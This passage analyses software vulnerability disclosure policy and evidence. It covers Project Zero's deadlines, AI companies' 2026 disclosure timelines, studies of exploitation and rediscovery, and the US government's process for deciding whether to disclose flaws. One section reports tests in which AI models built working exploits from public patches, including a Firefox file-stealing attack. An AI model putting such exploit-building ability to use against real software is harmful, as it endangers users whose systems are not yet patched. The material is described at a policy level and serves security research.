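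| 3 January 2028 | After 30 days, fixed or not |

Under the original rule, a vendor that patched a flaw quickly had the details published sooner, when many of its users had not yet installed the patch. The changes of 2020 and 2021 addressed this problem. Willis (2020) described the 2020 changes as adding thorough patches and better patch adoption to the existing goal of speed. The 2021 rule, known as 90+30, then gave users a month to install the patch before the details were published.

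Vendors usually meet the deadline. Between February 2015, when the grace period began, and July 2025, Project Zero counted 1,927 flaws. Vendors fixed 1,629 of them within 90 days and another 238 during the 14 extra days, and the team published 60 without a patch. Project Zero puts the success rate at 96.9%. Without the grace period, it would be about 85%. The team introduced the grace period for patches that were waiting for a monthly release date, which probably accounts for some of the 238 fixes.

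A high success rate shows that vendors can meet a 90-day deadline, but not that the deadline made them faster. The comparison with Google's earlier experience is better evidence of that, as are changes at two vendors. One became 40% faster over seven years at responding to reports about the same product, and another doubled the frequency of its security updates. But these are Project Zero's own figures, and vendors had other reasons to improve their security during those years.

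By its own count, Google's team extended the deadline in only 10 of 2,103 cases, including 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, a group of flaws in computer processors. This consistency makes the threat to publish credible, but it also means that the team sometimes publishes a flaw that users can't yet fix. Project Zero argues that this gives attackers little help, because a report usually covers only one of several flaws that an attack needs, and anyone able to develop the rest could usually have found another way in. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, Project Zero is claiming that very few people are in the Goldilocks zone.

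In July 2025 the team also began to announce a flaw's existence within about a week of reporting it. The announcement gives the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but no technical details. Willis explained that many patches have to pass through two companies. For example, a chip maker may fix its driver, but a phone's owner is safe only after the phone maker includes the fix in an update. With early notice, the phone maker knows to ask for the fix. He conceded that the notices might bring unwelcome attention to vendors that supply their users directly, but such vendors were a minority of those receiving the team's reports. The team was still announcing flaws this way in November 2026, when its list, *Reporting Transparency*, showed new reports to Apple with a deadline in late January 2027.

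### The shorter deadlines of 2026

On 13 November 2026 the team replaced 90+30 with a fixed date. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, gives three reasons, all resulting from the use of AI to find and exploit flaws. Attackers are now more likely to discover a reported flaw during the embargo, and they can work out the details from a patch almost immediately. The team also finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, so it no longer has time to negotiate with vendors over whether each one counts as fixed.

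The new rule isn't stricter for everyone yet. Under 90+30, details were published on day 77 if the vendor released a patch on day 47, and on day 113 if it released one on day 83. In both cases, they would now be published on day 90. Publication therefore comes later than it used to for vendors that patch before day 60, and earlier for slower ones. Each day sooner that a vendor releases a patch also gives its users one more day to install it before the details appear. When the deadline falls to 30 days, a vendor that takes 20 days to release a patch will leave its users only ten days to install it.

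The change is hard to reconcile with the team's older defence of publishing unpatched flaws, which relied on the effort needed to turn a report into a working attack. If AI lets attackers reconstruct a flaw from a patch in almost no time, it should also help them use a detailed report, and missed deadlines will do more harm. Silvanovich accepts part of this point. She still sees short-term benefits in delay, and the deadline shortens in stages partly because vendors warned that a sudden change would expose unfixed flaws to attackers.

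Three days later the AI company Anthropic, which uses its Claude models to search other people's software for flaws, announced shorter deadlines of its own. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) sets a deadline of 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 days for others, down from 90 days for both. The new deadlines apply to reports made from 1 January 2027. Anthropic says the old norms were based on assumptions that are no longer true, namely that someone else was unlikely to find the same flaw and that fixes were made at human speed.

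Anthropic's rule is more flexible than Project Zero's. According to *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, a vendor that is making progress may get 14 more days, and Anthropic normally withholds full technical details until 30 days after a patch. It will also agree to a separate timetable for flaws in critical infrastructure and other software that is hard to update. This flexibility protects users of software that is slow to be patched, but it makes the threat of publication less certain. When Anthropic announced the change from its old 90-day deadline, it had not yet published some serious flaws that were already past that deadline, and it gave the affected projects another 30 days.

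The two organisations also disagree about whether a flaw's severity should affect its deadline. Silvanovich argues that it shouldn't, because severity affects how much damage a flaw does but not how likely attackers are to find it. The condition for the best protected period gives her some support, since greater damage raises both the benefit of secrecy and the harm from delay. But that condition treats each flaw separately. A maintainer with ten reports and time for five should start with the worst, and Anthropic's two windows encourage that. They also create a small loophole, because Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's severity rating, and a lower rating gives the maintainer 15 more days.

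OpenAI also expected AI to find many more flaws, but drew the opposite conclusion. In *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), it left its timelines open-ended because it thought more complex flaws might need more time and closer collaboration. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) says that the company usually publishes only with the vendor's consent, but reserves the right to publish without it for several reasons, including when the vendor doesn't respond or hasn't acted with appropriate diligence. The vendor therefore knows that OpenAI may publish, but not when. This avoids publishing a flaw just because an honest vendor ran out of time, but it lets a vendor that wants to delay argue at length about what counts as diligence.

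### The burden on vendors and maintainers

Vendors told Project Zero that a tight deadline could make them fix the flaws it reported before more dangerous ones that others had reported without a deadline. The team had already heard of vendors doing this. Project Zero replied that vendors would have to prioritise by impact once more researchers set deadlines. That may be right for a company that can hire more engineers, but a company that can't would still have to choose which flaws to fix first, and a deadline on every report wouldn't help it choose.

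Vendors also warned that some of them might stop trying if they saw no chance of meeting the deadline. In the model, $d\tau/dT$ is then zero, so a shorter protected period exposes users without making the patch arrive sooner. Silvanovich answers with the gradual schedule, which is meant to be challenging but realistic. The schedule gives vendors until January 2028 to become fast enough for the 30-day deadline, though the team could not know whether they would when it set that date.

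The objection is most serious for open-source projects that volunteers maintain. The economic argument for deadlines assumes that a vendor could fix flaws faster but saves money by waiting. A volunteer who looks after a software library in the evenings may have no time to go faster. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins predicted that maintainers would eventually "burn out and give up", as ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines as researchers tighten bug disclosure* reported. The article also cites the company VulnCheck, which counted 100,000 vulnerabilities discovered so far in 2026, more than double the total for 2025.

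Silvanovich replied on X that volunteer projects had fixed every flaw her team reported to them in 2026 within 30 days, except one that took 31. This is the most direct evidence against Hutchins's prediction, and it suggests that a 30-day deadline would have changed little for those projects. But the evidence covers only Project Zero's reports, which are unusually careful and often come with a suggested patch. Maintainers may also have fixed those flaws first and left other people's reports waiting, as the vendors had warned.

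Ivan Milenkovic of the security company Qualys called the vendors' concern about priorities fair, but told Infosecurity Magazine that "the alternative was letting attackers set the deadline". His point is strongest when attackers are likely to find the flaw soon anyway. Deadlines still don't give volunteer maintainers more time, so some have responded to maintainers by offering help. Anthropic says it will include a patch or other mitigation with its reports where possible, and agree on a sustainable pace before sending a project many of them. It also offers maintainers of critical projects free scans of their code, and the deadlines don't apply to findings from those scans that no human has reviewed.

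## How attackers use published details and patches

When a researcher publishes a report on a software flaw, attackers can learn from it that the flaw exists, where it is in the program, and how to exploit it. A bare warning gives them only a reason to search for the flaw, a technical description saves them the search, and working exploit code saves most of the remaining effort.

A patch also reveals where the flaw is, even if the vendor describes it as routine maintenance, because an attacker can compare the program before and after the update. With open-source software, anyone can read the changed lines. Vendors of closed software ship only machine code, which few people have had the skill to reverse-engineer. A vendor therefore can't send users a fix without also informing some attackers, who can then target users who haven't yet installed it.

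The earlier worked example assumed, for illustration, that publication triples the daily loss. Researchers have tried to measure the real effect by counting attacks before and after disclosure.

### Attacks before and after disclosure

In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) used data from honeypots, decoy computers put online to attract attackers, to compare attacks on secret flaws, published flaws without a patch, and published flaws with one. The patched flaws attracted the most attacks on average. When a patch came out for a flaw that nobody had published, attacks spiked and then gradually declined. When the flaw was already public, the patch reduced attacks, although they slowly rose again later. This pattern is consistent with attackers learning about flaws from patches, since a patch reveals little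 new about a flaw that is already well known.

Another of their results is more favorable to publication. Attacks on secret flaws rose slowly until the flaws were published, then fell rapidly.

Bilge and Dumitras (2013), in *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, reported a very different pattern on ordinary computers. They had records from 11 million machines whose owners had agreed to share data with the antivirus company Symantec, including a log of about 300 million distinct program files the machines had downloaded. They identified malicious files that exploited publicly known flaws and looked up when each file had first appeared. If a file was circulating before the flaw was disclosed, they counted the flaw as a zero-day.

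The 2012 paper "Before We Knew It" identified 18 zero-days, 11 of which nobody had previously recognised as such. Attackers had used them for an average of 312 days before disclosure, with a range of 19 days to 30 months. This supports Rauch's claim that exploits often circulated for months before a vendor heard of the problem. After disclosure, Symantec recorded between 183 and 85,000 more malicious files a day for these flaws, an increase of up to five orders of magnitude.

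That figure is the top of a wide range, and it counts distinct files rather than attacks or victims. Criminals can repackage one exploit in many files, but Bilge and Dumitras doubted that this alone could explain such a large increase. They thought it more likely that other criminals were reusing exploits that had already worked. This may partly explain why their result differs from the honeypot study's, since every flaw in their sample already had a working exploit for others to copy.

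Any sample of zero-days also leaves out the ones that nobody noticed. Bilge and Dumitras could find a flaw only if it later became public and attackers had used it through a program file that Symantec recognised, so their sample excludes any flaw that spies still use in secret. They also missed about eight known zero-days a year, including some that attackers had used against a few chosen targets. Widespread attacks make a flaw easier to discover, so some attacks may have begun to increase before disclosure and helped to bring it about.

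More recent counts have the same limitation. Google's *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counted 90 zero-days in 2025, against 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. All 90 had patches by the time the report was written. Less than 10% were in browsers, a marked decrease from 2021 and 2022. Charrier and colleagues credit safer browsers for the decrease, but add that attackers have also become better at hiding.

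### Why more attacks need not mean more harm

The daily harm from a flaw depends on how many attacks succeed and how much each success costs:

$$H = N \times v \times \ell.$$

Here $N$ is the number of attacks a day, $v$ is the share that succeed, and $\ell$ is the loss from each success. Suppose spies use a secret flaw ten times a day, always succeed, and do 100,000 dollars of damage each time, for a loss of 1 million dollars a day. After disclosure, criminals attack 10,000 times a day, but 99% of their targets have installed the patch or blocked the exploit, and each success costs 1,000 dollars. Attacks have increased a thousandfold, but the loss has fallen to 100,000 dollars a day. If attacks instead rose by five orders of magnitude, to a million a day, the loss would be 10 million dollars a day. So even a very large increase in attacks doesn't show whether disclosure did harm, unless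 one also knows who the victims were and how many had protected themselves.

Before disclosure, 15 of the 18 zero-days that Bilge and Dumitras found reached fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million machines. But the exceptions were serious. The Conficker worm infected about 370,000 machines over more than two months before anyone detected it.

A before-and-after comparison also has the wrong baseline, because the honeypot data suggest that attacks would have risen slowly even if the flaw had stayed secret. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* comes closer to the right baseline by comparing flaws disclosed in full with flaws disclosed in a limited way. Full disclosure did not change the total number of attacks, but it raised the risk of a first attack and spread the attacks over a larger share of possible targets. That probably means more harm, since a tenth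 attack on the same company adds less damage than a first attack on another.

Full disclosure had a larger effect when people were reporting many vulnerabilities at once, perhaps because security staff were too busy to deal with them all. If so, 2026 is a bad time for full disclosure, because people have reported more than twice as many vulnerabilities as in 2025.

### Published exploit code

Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute studied 473 vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited, according to Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development*. For about a third of them, someone had published exploit code before a patch was available, which gave attackers an average head start of 47 days. Companies that used the software were also slower to fix these vulnerabilities, even after the patch came out, so early exploit code doesn't seem to push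 users to act faster. This is compatible with the evidence that publication makes vendors write patches sooner, because installing the patches is up to the users.

The correlation may exaggerate the harm. Antivirus companies can use published code to recognise an exploit, so publication may have revealed attacks that were already happening. The study also covered only flaws that attackers exploited, which leaves out all the published code that nobody used. Even within the sample, only 6% of exploits turned up at more than one organisation in 100.

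Google's security company Mandiant, which investigates break-ins, analyzed 138 exploited flaws disclosed in 2023. It found no consistent relationship between the release of exploit code and the start of attacks, according to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*. One reason may be that some exploits are hard to use even when attackers have the details. Publishing exploit code before a patch exists probably does harm on average, but these studies don't reliably estimate how much.

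### A few flaws cause most of the attacks

*Underground Economics for Vulnerability Risk* (Allodi, 2018) cites Allodi's earlier finding that the top 10% of flaws accounted for 90% of attacks on about a million internet users. It also cites other researchers' estimate that attackers exploit only about 15% of disclosed flaws. So nearly all the good or harm from a disclosure policy comes from a small minority of flaws, and a researcher can't be sure in advance which ones.

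To find out why attacks are so concentrated, Allodi joined a Russian criminal market where members sold and rented exploits. The cheapest products were rented exploit kits, which handle every step of an attack for the customer. They averaged about 700 dollars for three weeks, while stand-alone exploits cost about 3,000 dollars. When an exploit's price doubled, the odds of finding it in large-scale attacks halved. Many criminals can share one cheap kit, so the few flaws it exploits account for many attacks.

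These criminals were slow to offer exploits for newly published flaws. Half of the stand-alone exploits first appeared in the market more than 75 days after the flaw was published, and half of those in kits appeared after more than 294 days. A newer exploit typically replaced an old one after about six months. A user who installed patches within two months would have been safe from most of the exploits on sale. But Allodi's findings apply only to untargeted attacks. Spies who choose an exploit to suit a particular victim may have much better ones, and Charrier and colleagues report that espionage groups linked to China increasingly share exploits and use them soon after disclosure.

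### Time-to-exploit in 2026

Security companies publish figures for time-to-exploit, which is the time between a flaw's disclosure or patch and its first known use in an attack. Recent figures range from minus seven days to 80 days, largely because they measure from different events and include different flaws. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises Mandiant's investigations of the previous year. *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (VulnCheck, 2026) covers the first half of 2026. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed, uses the catalogue of exploited flaws kept by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency.

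| Source | Start of the clock | Flaws included | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kutscher | Release of the patch | Exploited flaws that Mandiant tracked | Mean of about −7 days in 2025 |
| VulnCheck | Publication in the CVE list | All flaws with first evidence of exploitation in the period | Median of 80 days in early 2026 |
| Lbath and colleagues | Publication in the CVE list | Flaws that CISA listed within 90 days | Median of 2 to 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026 |

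Mandiant's mean was 63 days in 2018 and 2019 and 5 days in 2023, according to Lbath and colleagues. Kutscher takes the negative figure to mean that attackers now routinely exploit flaws before a patch comes out. That is a fair reading, but the figure doesn't show how fast attackers can learn from a patch, because in those cases none existed yet.

Suppose attackers exploit five flaws ten days after the patch and five others 24 days before it. The mean time from patch to exploitation is −7 days, although the users of half the products had ten days to install the patch. If only two of the ten flaws were zero-days, the mean would be about +3 days, even though attackers worked just as fast. A single zero-day that attackers had used for two years before the patch could also pull down the mean of a small sample.

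Flaws that attackers first exploited after the patch are more useful for judging the patch gap. Mandiant's 2023 sample had 41 of these and 97 zero-days. Attackers exploited 12% of the 41 within a day of the patch, 29% within a week and 56% within a month, according to CPO Magazine. In earlier years, attackers took more than six months to exploit at least a quarter of such flaws.

VulnCheck found evidence of first exploitation for 495 flaws in the first half of 2026. Attackers had exploited 23.4% of them on or before the day they were published in the CVE list, compared with about 29% in 2025 and 23.6% in 2024. Not all of these were zero-days. VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity explains in Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026) that sometimes a vendor announces a flaw and attackers exploit it before the CVE entry appears.

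The later part of the distribution did speed up. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reported that VulnCheck's median time from publication to first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80. VulnCheck counted 80 of 884 flaws (9%) in 2025 that attackers first used between one day and one month after publication, and 75 of 495 (15%) in the first half of 2026. This is when one would expect attackers to be learning from patches and published details. Even so, 61% of the 495 flaws were first known to be exploited more than a month after publication, and 30% more than a year after.

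Lbath and colleagues get much shorter times because they leave out flaws that took CISA more than 90 days to list. They found no trend, but Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) reports that the median fell from 8.5 to 5.0 days in the same catalogue. Since the two analyses disagree about whether attackers are getting faster, the change is probably small or depends on which flaws one selects.

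### AI systems that turn patches into exploits

Laboratory tests show a much larger change than the attack records do. In June 2026 Anthropic published a test of its models on patches for flaws made public after the models' training data ended. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected partners, built 8 working exploits from 18 Firefox patches. It also built 8 from 21 patches for the core of Windows, even though Microsoft doesn't publish that source code. The slowest Windows exploit took about 5.7 hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026).

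Few attackers could use Mythos Preview, but anyone can download an open-weight model. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes tests of one such model, Z.ai's GLM 5.3, at the research organisation Epoch AI. Its definition of "patch gap" is broader, with the gap beginning when a fix becomes public in the source code, which can be before the vendor releases the update. *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, publishes the browser's security fixes in the source code, described as ordinary improvements, before shipping them.

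For each Firefox version, the model received the browser, some simple tools and everything public on the release day. It was told to look for fixes that had not yet shipped, and then worked without help. Its task was to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker. The model succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026, for about 1,000 dollars of computing each. It had up to 48 hours, and its fastest attempt took 12. It recognised which changes were security fixes despite Mozilla's bland descriptions.

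The 1,000-dollar figure is somewhat misleading, because Epoch AI spent more than 100,000 dollars on the Firefox project in total, including the test environment. The six successes were also not fully independent, because the attacks on the most recent versions all used the same unpublished flaw in addition to the one the fix revealed. Mozilla closed that unpublished flaw in the next release. Similar attacks on Google's Chrome browser failed after about the same total spending. But the Firefox attacks also weaken Project Zero's old argument that a detailed report gives attackers little help because an attack usually needs several flaws. In this case, an AI system could help supply the additional flaw.

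Attackers may not yet be doing this on a large scale. Lbath and colleagues found no source that attributes a measurable share of break-ins to AI systems. But their time-to-attack figures only cover flaws published up to mid-July 2026, and VulnCheck's stop at the end of June. Z.ai released GLM 5.3 in August, so neither dataset can show what happened after attackers could download it.

### Whether withholding details still buys time

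How much a delay helps depends on how quickly users install the patch and how long the delay keeps attackers from an exploit. Lbath and colleagues cite a measurement of 8.4 million vulnerable machines in which silent automatic updates had patched half after 27 days. If the rest updated at the same steady rate, about 54% would be patched after 30 days, but only about 5% after two. Withholding the details for a month could therefore protect about half the users from attackers who need those details, but almost none from attackers who can rebuild the exploit from the patch in two days.

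Withholding details, especially exploit code, still delays criminals who wait for someone else to do the difficult work. Allodi's market data and the many late first attacks in VulnCheck's counts suggest that many criminals have waited this way. Withholding is much less effective against anyone with a capable AI model and a modest budget, especially if the product is open source. Project Zero dropped its 30-day delay after patches for this reason. That decision makes sense as a forecast, but attack records through mid-2026 don't show that the delay had already become useless. For software that users take weeks to update, withholding exploit code for a few weeks is still a sensible precaution.

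Keeping a fix secret until its release may now be more useful than withholding the details afterwards. Ament and colleagues advise projects to keep security fixes private until they are ready to ship, and then to ship them faster. Firefox and Chrome already release updates every week. Many organisations can't install updates that quickly, because they have to test each patch first and may have to shut down systems to install it. Lbath and colleagues cite a finding by the telecommunications company Verizon that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025. Withholding details for another month would probably not have given them enough time to fix the rest.

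## Independent rediscovery and the cost of secrecy

Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library that many websites used, was in the code for years before anyone reported it. In 2014 a Google researcher and the Finnish company Codenomicon found it independently within days of each other. Anyone who finds a flaw and keeps it secret risks an attacker finding it too, so the case for secrecy depends mainly on how likely rediscovery is.

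### Rescorla's argument against disclosure

The security engineer Eric Rescorla built a cost comparison around this chance. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, which he circulated in 2004 and published in 2005, considers a researcher who is the first person to find a flaw. If the researcher discloses it, attackers will use it against people who are slow to patch, at a cost of $C_{pub}$. If the researcher stays silent and no attacker finds the flaw, it costs nothing. If an attacker does find it, users suffer a period of private exploitation that costs $C_{priv}$. Eventually somebody notices the attacks, the flaw becomes public, and users bear $C_{pub}$ as well. With a chance $p_r$ of rediscovery, disclosure reduces the expected cost only if

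$$p_r(C_{priv}+C_{pub})>C_{pub}.$$

Suppose public exploitation causes 100 units of harm and private exploitation causes 50. Disclosure then causes 100 units for certain, while silence causes both harms, 150 units in total, with probability $p_r$, the chance of rediscovery. The expected harm from silence is therefore $150p_r$, so disclosure is better only if $p_r$ is above two thirds.

Rescorla thought the real chance was much lower. He assumed that people find flaws in random order, so two people will rarely find the same one in a program with a huge number of them. If a program had few flaws, each fix would noticeably reduce the number left, and discoveries would slow down as the program aged. He looked for this slowdown in a US government index of vulnerabilities, but none of the four operating systems he examined clearly showed it. He also grouped flaws by the year they entered the code,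 from 1997 to 2000, and only the 1999 group showed a clear decline in discoveries. When he fitted a curve to all 1,391 flaws, which he expected to exaggerate the decline, it still took years for people to find half of them. His paper gives this half-life as 2.5 years in one place and about 3.5 in another.

Rescorla then considered the case where attackers eventually find every flaw. Silence would still postpone the harm, and economists usually count later harm for less. If harm a year from now counts for 3% less than harm today, disclosure is justified only if an attacker's discovery would do at least 12% more harm than a researcher's disclosure. If it counts for 12% less, the discovery must do at least 52% more harm. Rescorla thought even a 10% difference was unlikely, partly because of an estimate that attackers keep a flaw to themselves for only about a month.

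That estimate now looks too low, since Bilge and Dumitras found that private attacks using the zero-days they studied lasted 312 days on average. In the earlier worked example, private attacks lasting that long would do more than three times as much harm as the attacks that follow a patch, although the real ratio depends on how many victims there were and who they were. Automatic updates have also reduced $C_{pub}$ for many products, and Rescorla said such a reduction would make disclosure more attractive.

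### Whether the stock of flaws shrinks

Rescorla admitted that his data were in bad shape and asked for better. Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, responded by studying OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers take particular care over security. He used the code's recorded history to find when each flaw had been introduced, and saw signs that the number of remaining flaws was shrinking. Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Milk or Wine*, repeated the analysis with more data, covering 7.5 years and fifteen versions. The decline started later and was slower than Ozment had estimated, but this time the statistical evidence was strong. They also found that 62% of the reported flaws had been in the code since the start of the study, so people were still finding old mistakes many years later.

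Ozment chose OpenBSD because he expected it to favour the idea that searching for flaws pays off. He also couldn't measure how many people were looking, so some of the decline might reflect a loss of interest. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years and added nine years of data on Firefox, which has a much larger audience. Both became less vulnerable with time, which makes it hard to argue that the stock of flaws is effectively infinite, at least for well-maintained software.

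Even a very large stock of flaws doesn't make rediscovery rare if everyone searches in the same places. When Rescorla defended his paper on a mailing list, Thor Lancelot Simon replied that, in his experience, the flaws he found were the ones others were likely to find. Rescorla agreed that the question was open and needed more study. Ozment suggested that discoveries overlap because people use similar tools, the security-critical part of a program may be small, and news of a new kind of mistake sends everyone looking for more examples.

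Ozment also counted independent rediscoveries in Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004. The bulletins credited outside reporters for 182 flaws, and 14 of these (7.7%) had been reported independently by two or three people. This is probably an undercount, because a rediscovery was counted only if the second finder reported the flaw before the patch came out and Microsoft chose to mention it.

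### Two estimates from 2017

In 2017 two groups published larger studies and reached quite different results. For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) of the RAND Corporation obtained data covering 2002 to 2016 on 207 exploits from a private group that had supplied governments. Other people found and made public 5.76% of the stockpiled flaws in a typical year, and 0.87% in a typical 90-day period. A flaw stayed secret for 6.9 years on average. A quarter became public within about 18 months, and another quarter stayed secret for more than 9.5 years.

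*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) used 2,679 records of flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and OpenSSL. It counted a flaw as rediscovered if at least two separate parties had reported it. The rate was 12.7% overall, ranging from 3.5% for OpenSSL to 21.9% for Android, with Chrome at 10.8%. More than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the original report. Within three months, the rates had reached 9.5% for Chrome and 20.2% for Android, at least ten times the RAND figure for 90 days.

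Much of the gap probably comes from differences in the flaws and in who was looking for them. The private group kept flaws that were useful for spying, and its staff may have looked in places and used methods that public researchers did not. The people who reported browser flaws were often searching the same code with the same automatic tools. Herr and colleagues counted a flaw as rediscovered when both Google's own testing system and an outsider found it, which is reasonable because attackers can use such tools too. How hard a flaw is to find may also matter. Bugcrowd, which runs reward programmes for flaw reports, told Herr and colleagues that 16.9% of its most severe flaws had duplicates, compared with 28.1% in the next tier down.

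The studies also counted different events. Ablon and Bogart could detect a rediscovery only if the flaw became public, so they missed any other spy agency or criminal who found it and kept quiet. Herr and colleagues could detect one only between the first report and the patch, because people have little reason to report a flaw that already has a fix. They describe their rates as annual, but a flaw patched after six weeks had only six weeks to attract a second report, so the figures are too low as annual rates. But some people may have reported the same flaw under several names to collect more rewards, which would make the figures too high.

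RAND's two main results are also hard to reconcile. If flaws became public at a constant rate and lasted 6.9 years on average, about 13% would become public each year, not 5.76%. This may be partly because a flaw can become public without rediscovery, for example when its original finder publishes it. The yearly rate also varied a lot, and Ablon and Bogart reported the median. The following table projects each figure forward, assuming a constant yearly chance.

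| Basis of the estimate | Found or public after 1 year | After 3 years | After 7 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart, yearly rediscovery | 6% | 16% | 34% |
| Ablon and Bogart, average lifetime | 13% | 35% | 64% |
| Herr and colleagues, all products | 13% | 33% | 61% |
| Herr and colleagues, Android | 22% | 52% | 82% |

The projections for later years are rough. If people find the easy flaws early, the yearly chance of rediscovery should fall because the remaining flaws are harder to find. Even so, the estimates differ more about the first few months than about whether a secret will last a decade. In the earlier loss model, if attackers found flaws at a rate of 5.76% a year, silence would become worse than a 90-day private period after about three years. At 12.7% a year, this would happen after about two years. A low rate of rediscovery can therefore justify keeping a flaw secret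 for a while, but it is a poor argument for keeping it secret indefinitely.

### How the US government decides

Unlike ordinary researchers, governments can use software flaws to spy on other countries or investigate crimes, which gives them a reason to keep the flaws secret. In the US, agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) to decide together whether to keep a flaw secret or tell the vendor. "Equities" are the competing interests they must weigh.

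Ablon explained in RAND's press release, *Study examines 200 real-world 'zero-day' software vulnerabilities* (2017), that if an adversary already knows of a flaw, disclosing it leads to a patch that protects the country's own computers. If the adversary doesn't know, disclosure helps the adversary protect itself while keeping its own secret flaws in reserve. A government would therefore want to know how much its stockpile overlaps with its adversaries'. Ablon and Bogart had no data on adversaries, so they used public discoveries as a substitute and acknowledged that this was a weak assumption.

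After Heartbleed, the White House cybersecurity coordinator, Michael Daniel, published nine questions for officials to consider. Several concern the possible harm, such as how widely critical infrastructure uses the product and what a hostile country or criminal group could do with the flaw. Others cover how badly the government needs the intelligence, whether it could get it another way, and whether it could use the flaw briefly and then disclose it. Daniel also asked how likely other people were to discover the flaw, whether the government would notice if they exploited it, and whether anyone could patch it. The White House published a longer set of criteria in November 2017.

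Researchers can offer the government little help in answering the question about rediscovery. In the July 2017 version of their paper, Herr and colleagues suggested that rediscovery of flaws kept by the US government might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year, according to the security company Pindrop. They removed this calculation in October because nobody outside the government knows what kinds of flaws it holds. Agencies may prefer unusual flaws that others rarely find, but they may also want flaws in the popular products that everyone else is searching.

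### EternalBlue and the risk of theft

Daniel's 2014 list did not include the likelihood that someone would steal the secret. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had an exploit called EternalBlue for a flaw in Microsoft Windows file sharing. Someone obtained it along with other NSA tools, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published them in April 2017, a month after Microsoft released a patch. In May, criminals or state hackers used EternalBlue in WannaCry, a worm that spread between unpatched computers, encrypted their files and demanded a ransom. It disrupted hospitals in Britain and companies in many other countries.

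Nobody had to rediscover the flaw for this to happen. Herr and colleagues note that others had previously found and used only one of five serious flaws in the leak. They warn against treating this as a rediscovery rate, since the leak may not represent the NSA's whole stock. But the finding suggests that criminals can obtain a flaw even when it is hard to find.

Theft also differs from rediscovery because it can expose an agency's whole collection of flaws at once. Suppose an agency keeps 100 flaws. At RAND's yearly rate, other people would find about six of them in a year, probably at different times. If there is also a 2% chance each year that someone steals the collection, the expected loss is only two flaws a year, but an actual theft would expose all 100. The thief would also get working exploits, which took RAND's private group a median of 22 days each to develop. The agency can reduce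 this risk by guarding its tools better, keeping fewer of them, or disclosing each flaw sooner, but not by choosing obscure flaws.

It's less clear how much of WannaCry's harm earlier disclosure would have prevented. The worm spread about two months after the patch came out, so its victims either hadn't installed the patch or couldn't. Some might not have installed it even after a year, but others were just slow, and an earlier patch would have helped them. Warning the vendor promptly after a theft helps for the same reason, but it doesn't make up for the years in which users could have been updating.

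### Duplicate reports and AI

Most of these estimates describe people searching with older tools. AI systems could make rediscovery more common because many people now point similar models at the same code with similar instructions. Project Zero and Anthropic both gave more frequent rediscovery as a reason for shortening their deadlines in 2026, but neither published a rediscovery rate with its announcement.

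According to Google's *Expanding Transparency*, the company's reward programme was receiving 15 times as many duplicate reports in 2026 as in 2023. Google didn't say how many reports it received in total, so the share of duplicates may not have risen. If 100 of 1,000 reports were duplicates in 2023 and the total has since grown fifteenfold, 1,500 of 15,000 would now be duplicates, which is still 10%. Reports have also become three times as long on average. AI tools can write them, so people who once wouldn't have bothered to report a flaw may do so now.

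In April 2026 the security researcher Himanshu Anand reported a flaw that let anyone get goods from an online store for free, and the vendor told him that he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. According to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, an employee who sorted such reports told him that once someone finds a flaw with an AI tool, nearly identical reports arrive within days. This is a single case, told by someone who was arguing for faster disclosure. Many people would look for a way to check out without paying, so the case should not be treated as typical of subtle flaws in an operating system.

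A Linux case a few weeks later involved harder flaws. Hyunwoo Kim had arranged a five-day embargo for a flaw he called Dirty Frag, so that Linux distributors could prepare patches. Within hours, other people who had independently found the same class of flaw published it. Only a week earlier, another team had announced a serious Linux flaw found with an hour-long AI scan, and the announcement may have led others to look in the same place. Rediscovery of this kind is partly a response to publication, as Ozment had suggested, so a rate measured in a quiet month could be much too low after a famous find.

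Anand asked how many people find a flaw and stay quiet if ten honest researchers report it. If each finder independently has a 1% chance of being malicious, there is about a 10% chance that at least one malicious person finds the flaw before the eleventh honest report. If each finder's chance of being malicious is 5%, that figure rises to 43%, and at 20% it is 91%. Nobody knows the true percentage, and it probably varies by product. Criminals have little use for many of the flaws that earn researchers rewards, while spies may search for flaws that reward programmes rarely receive.

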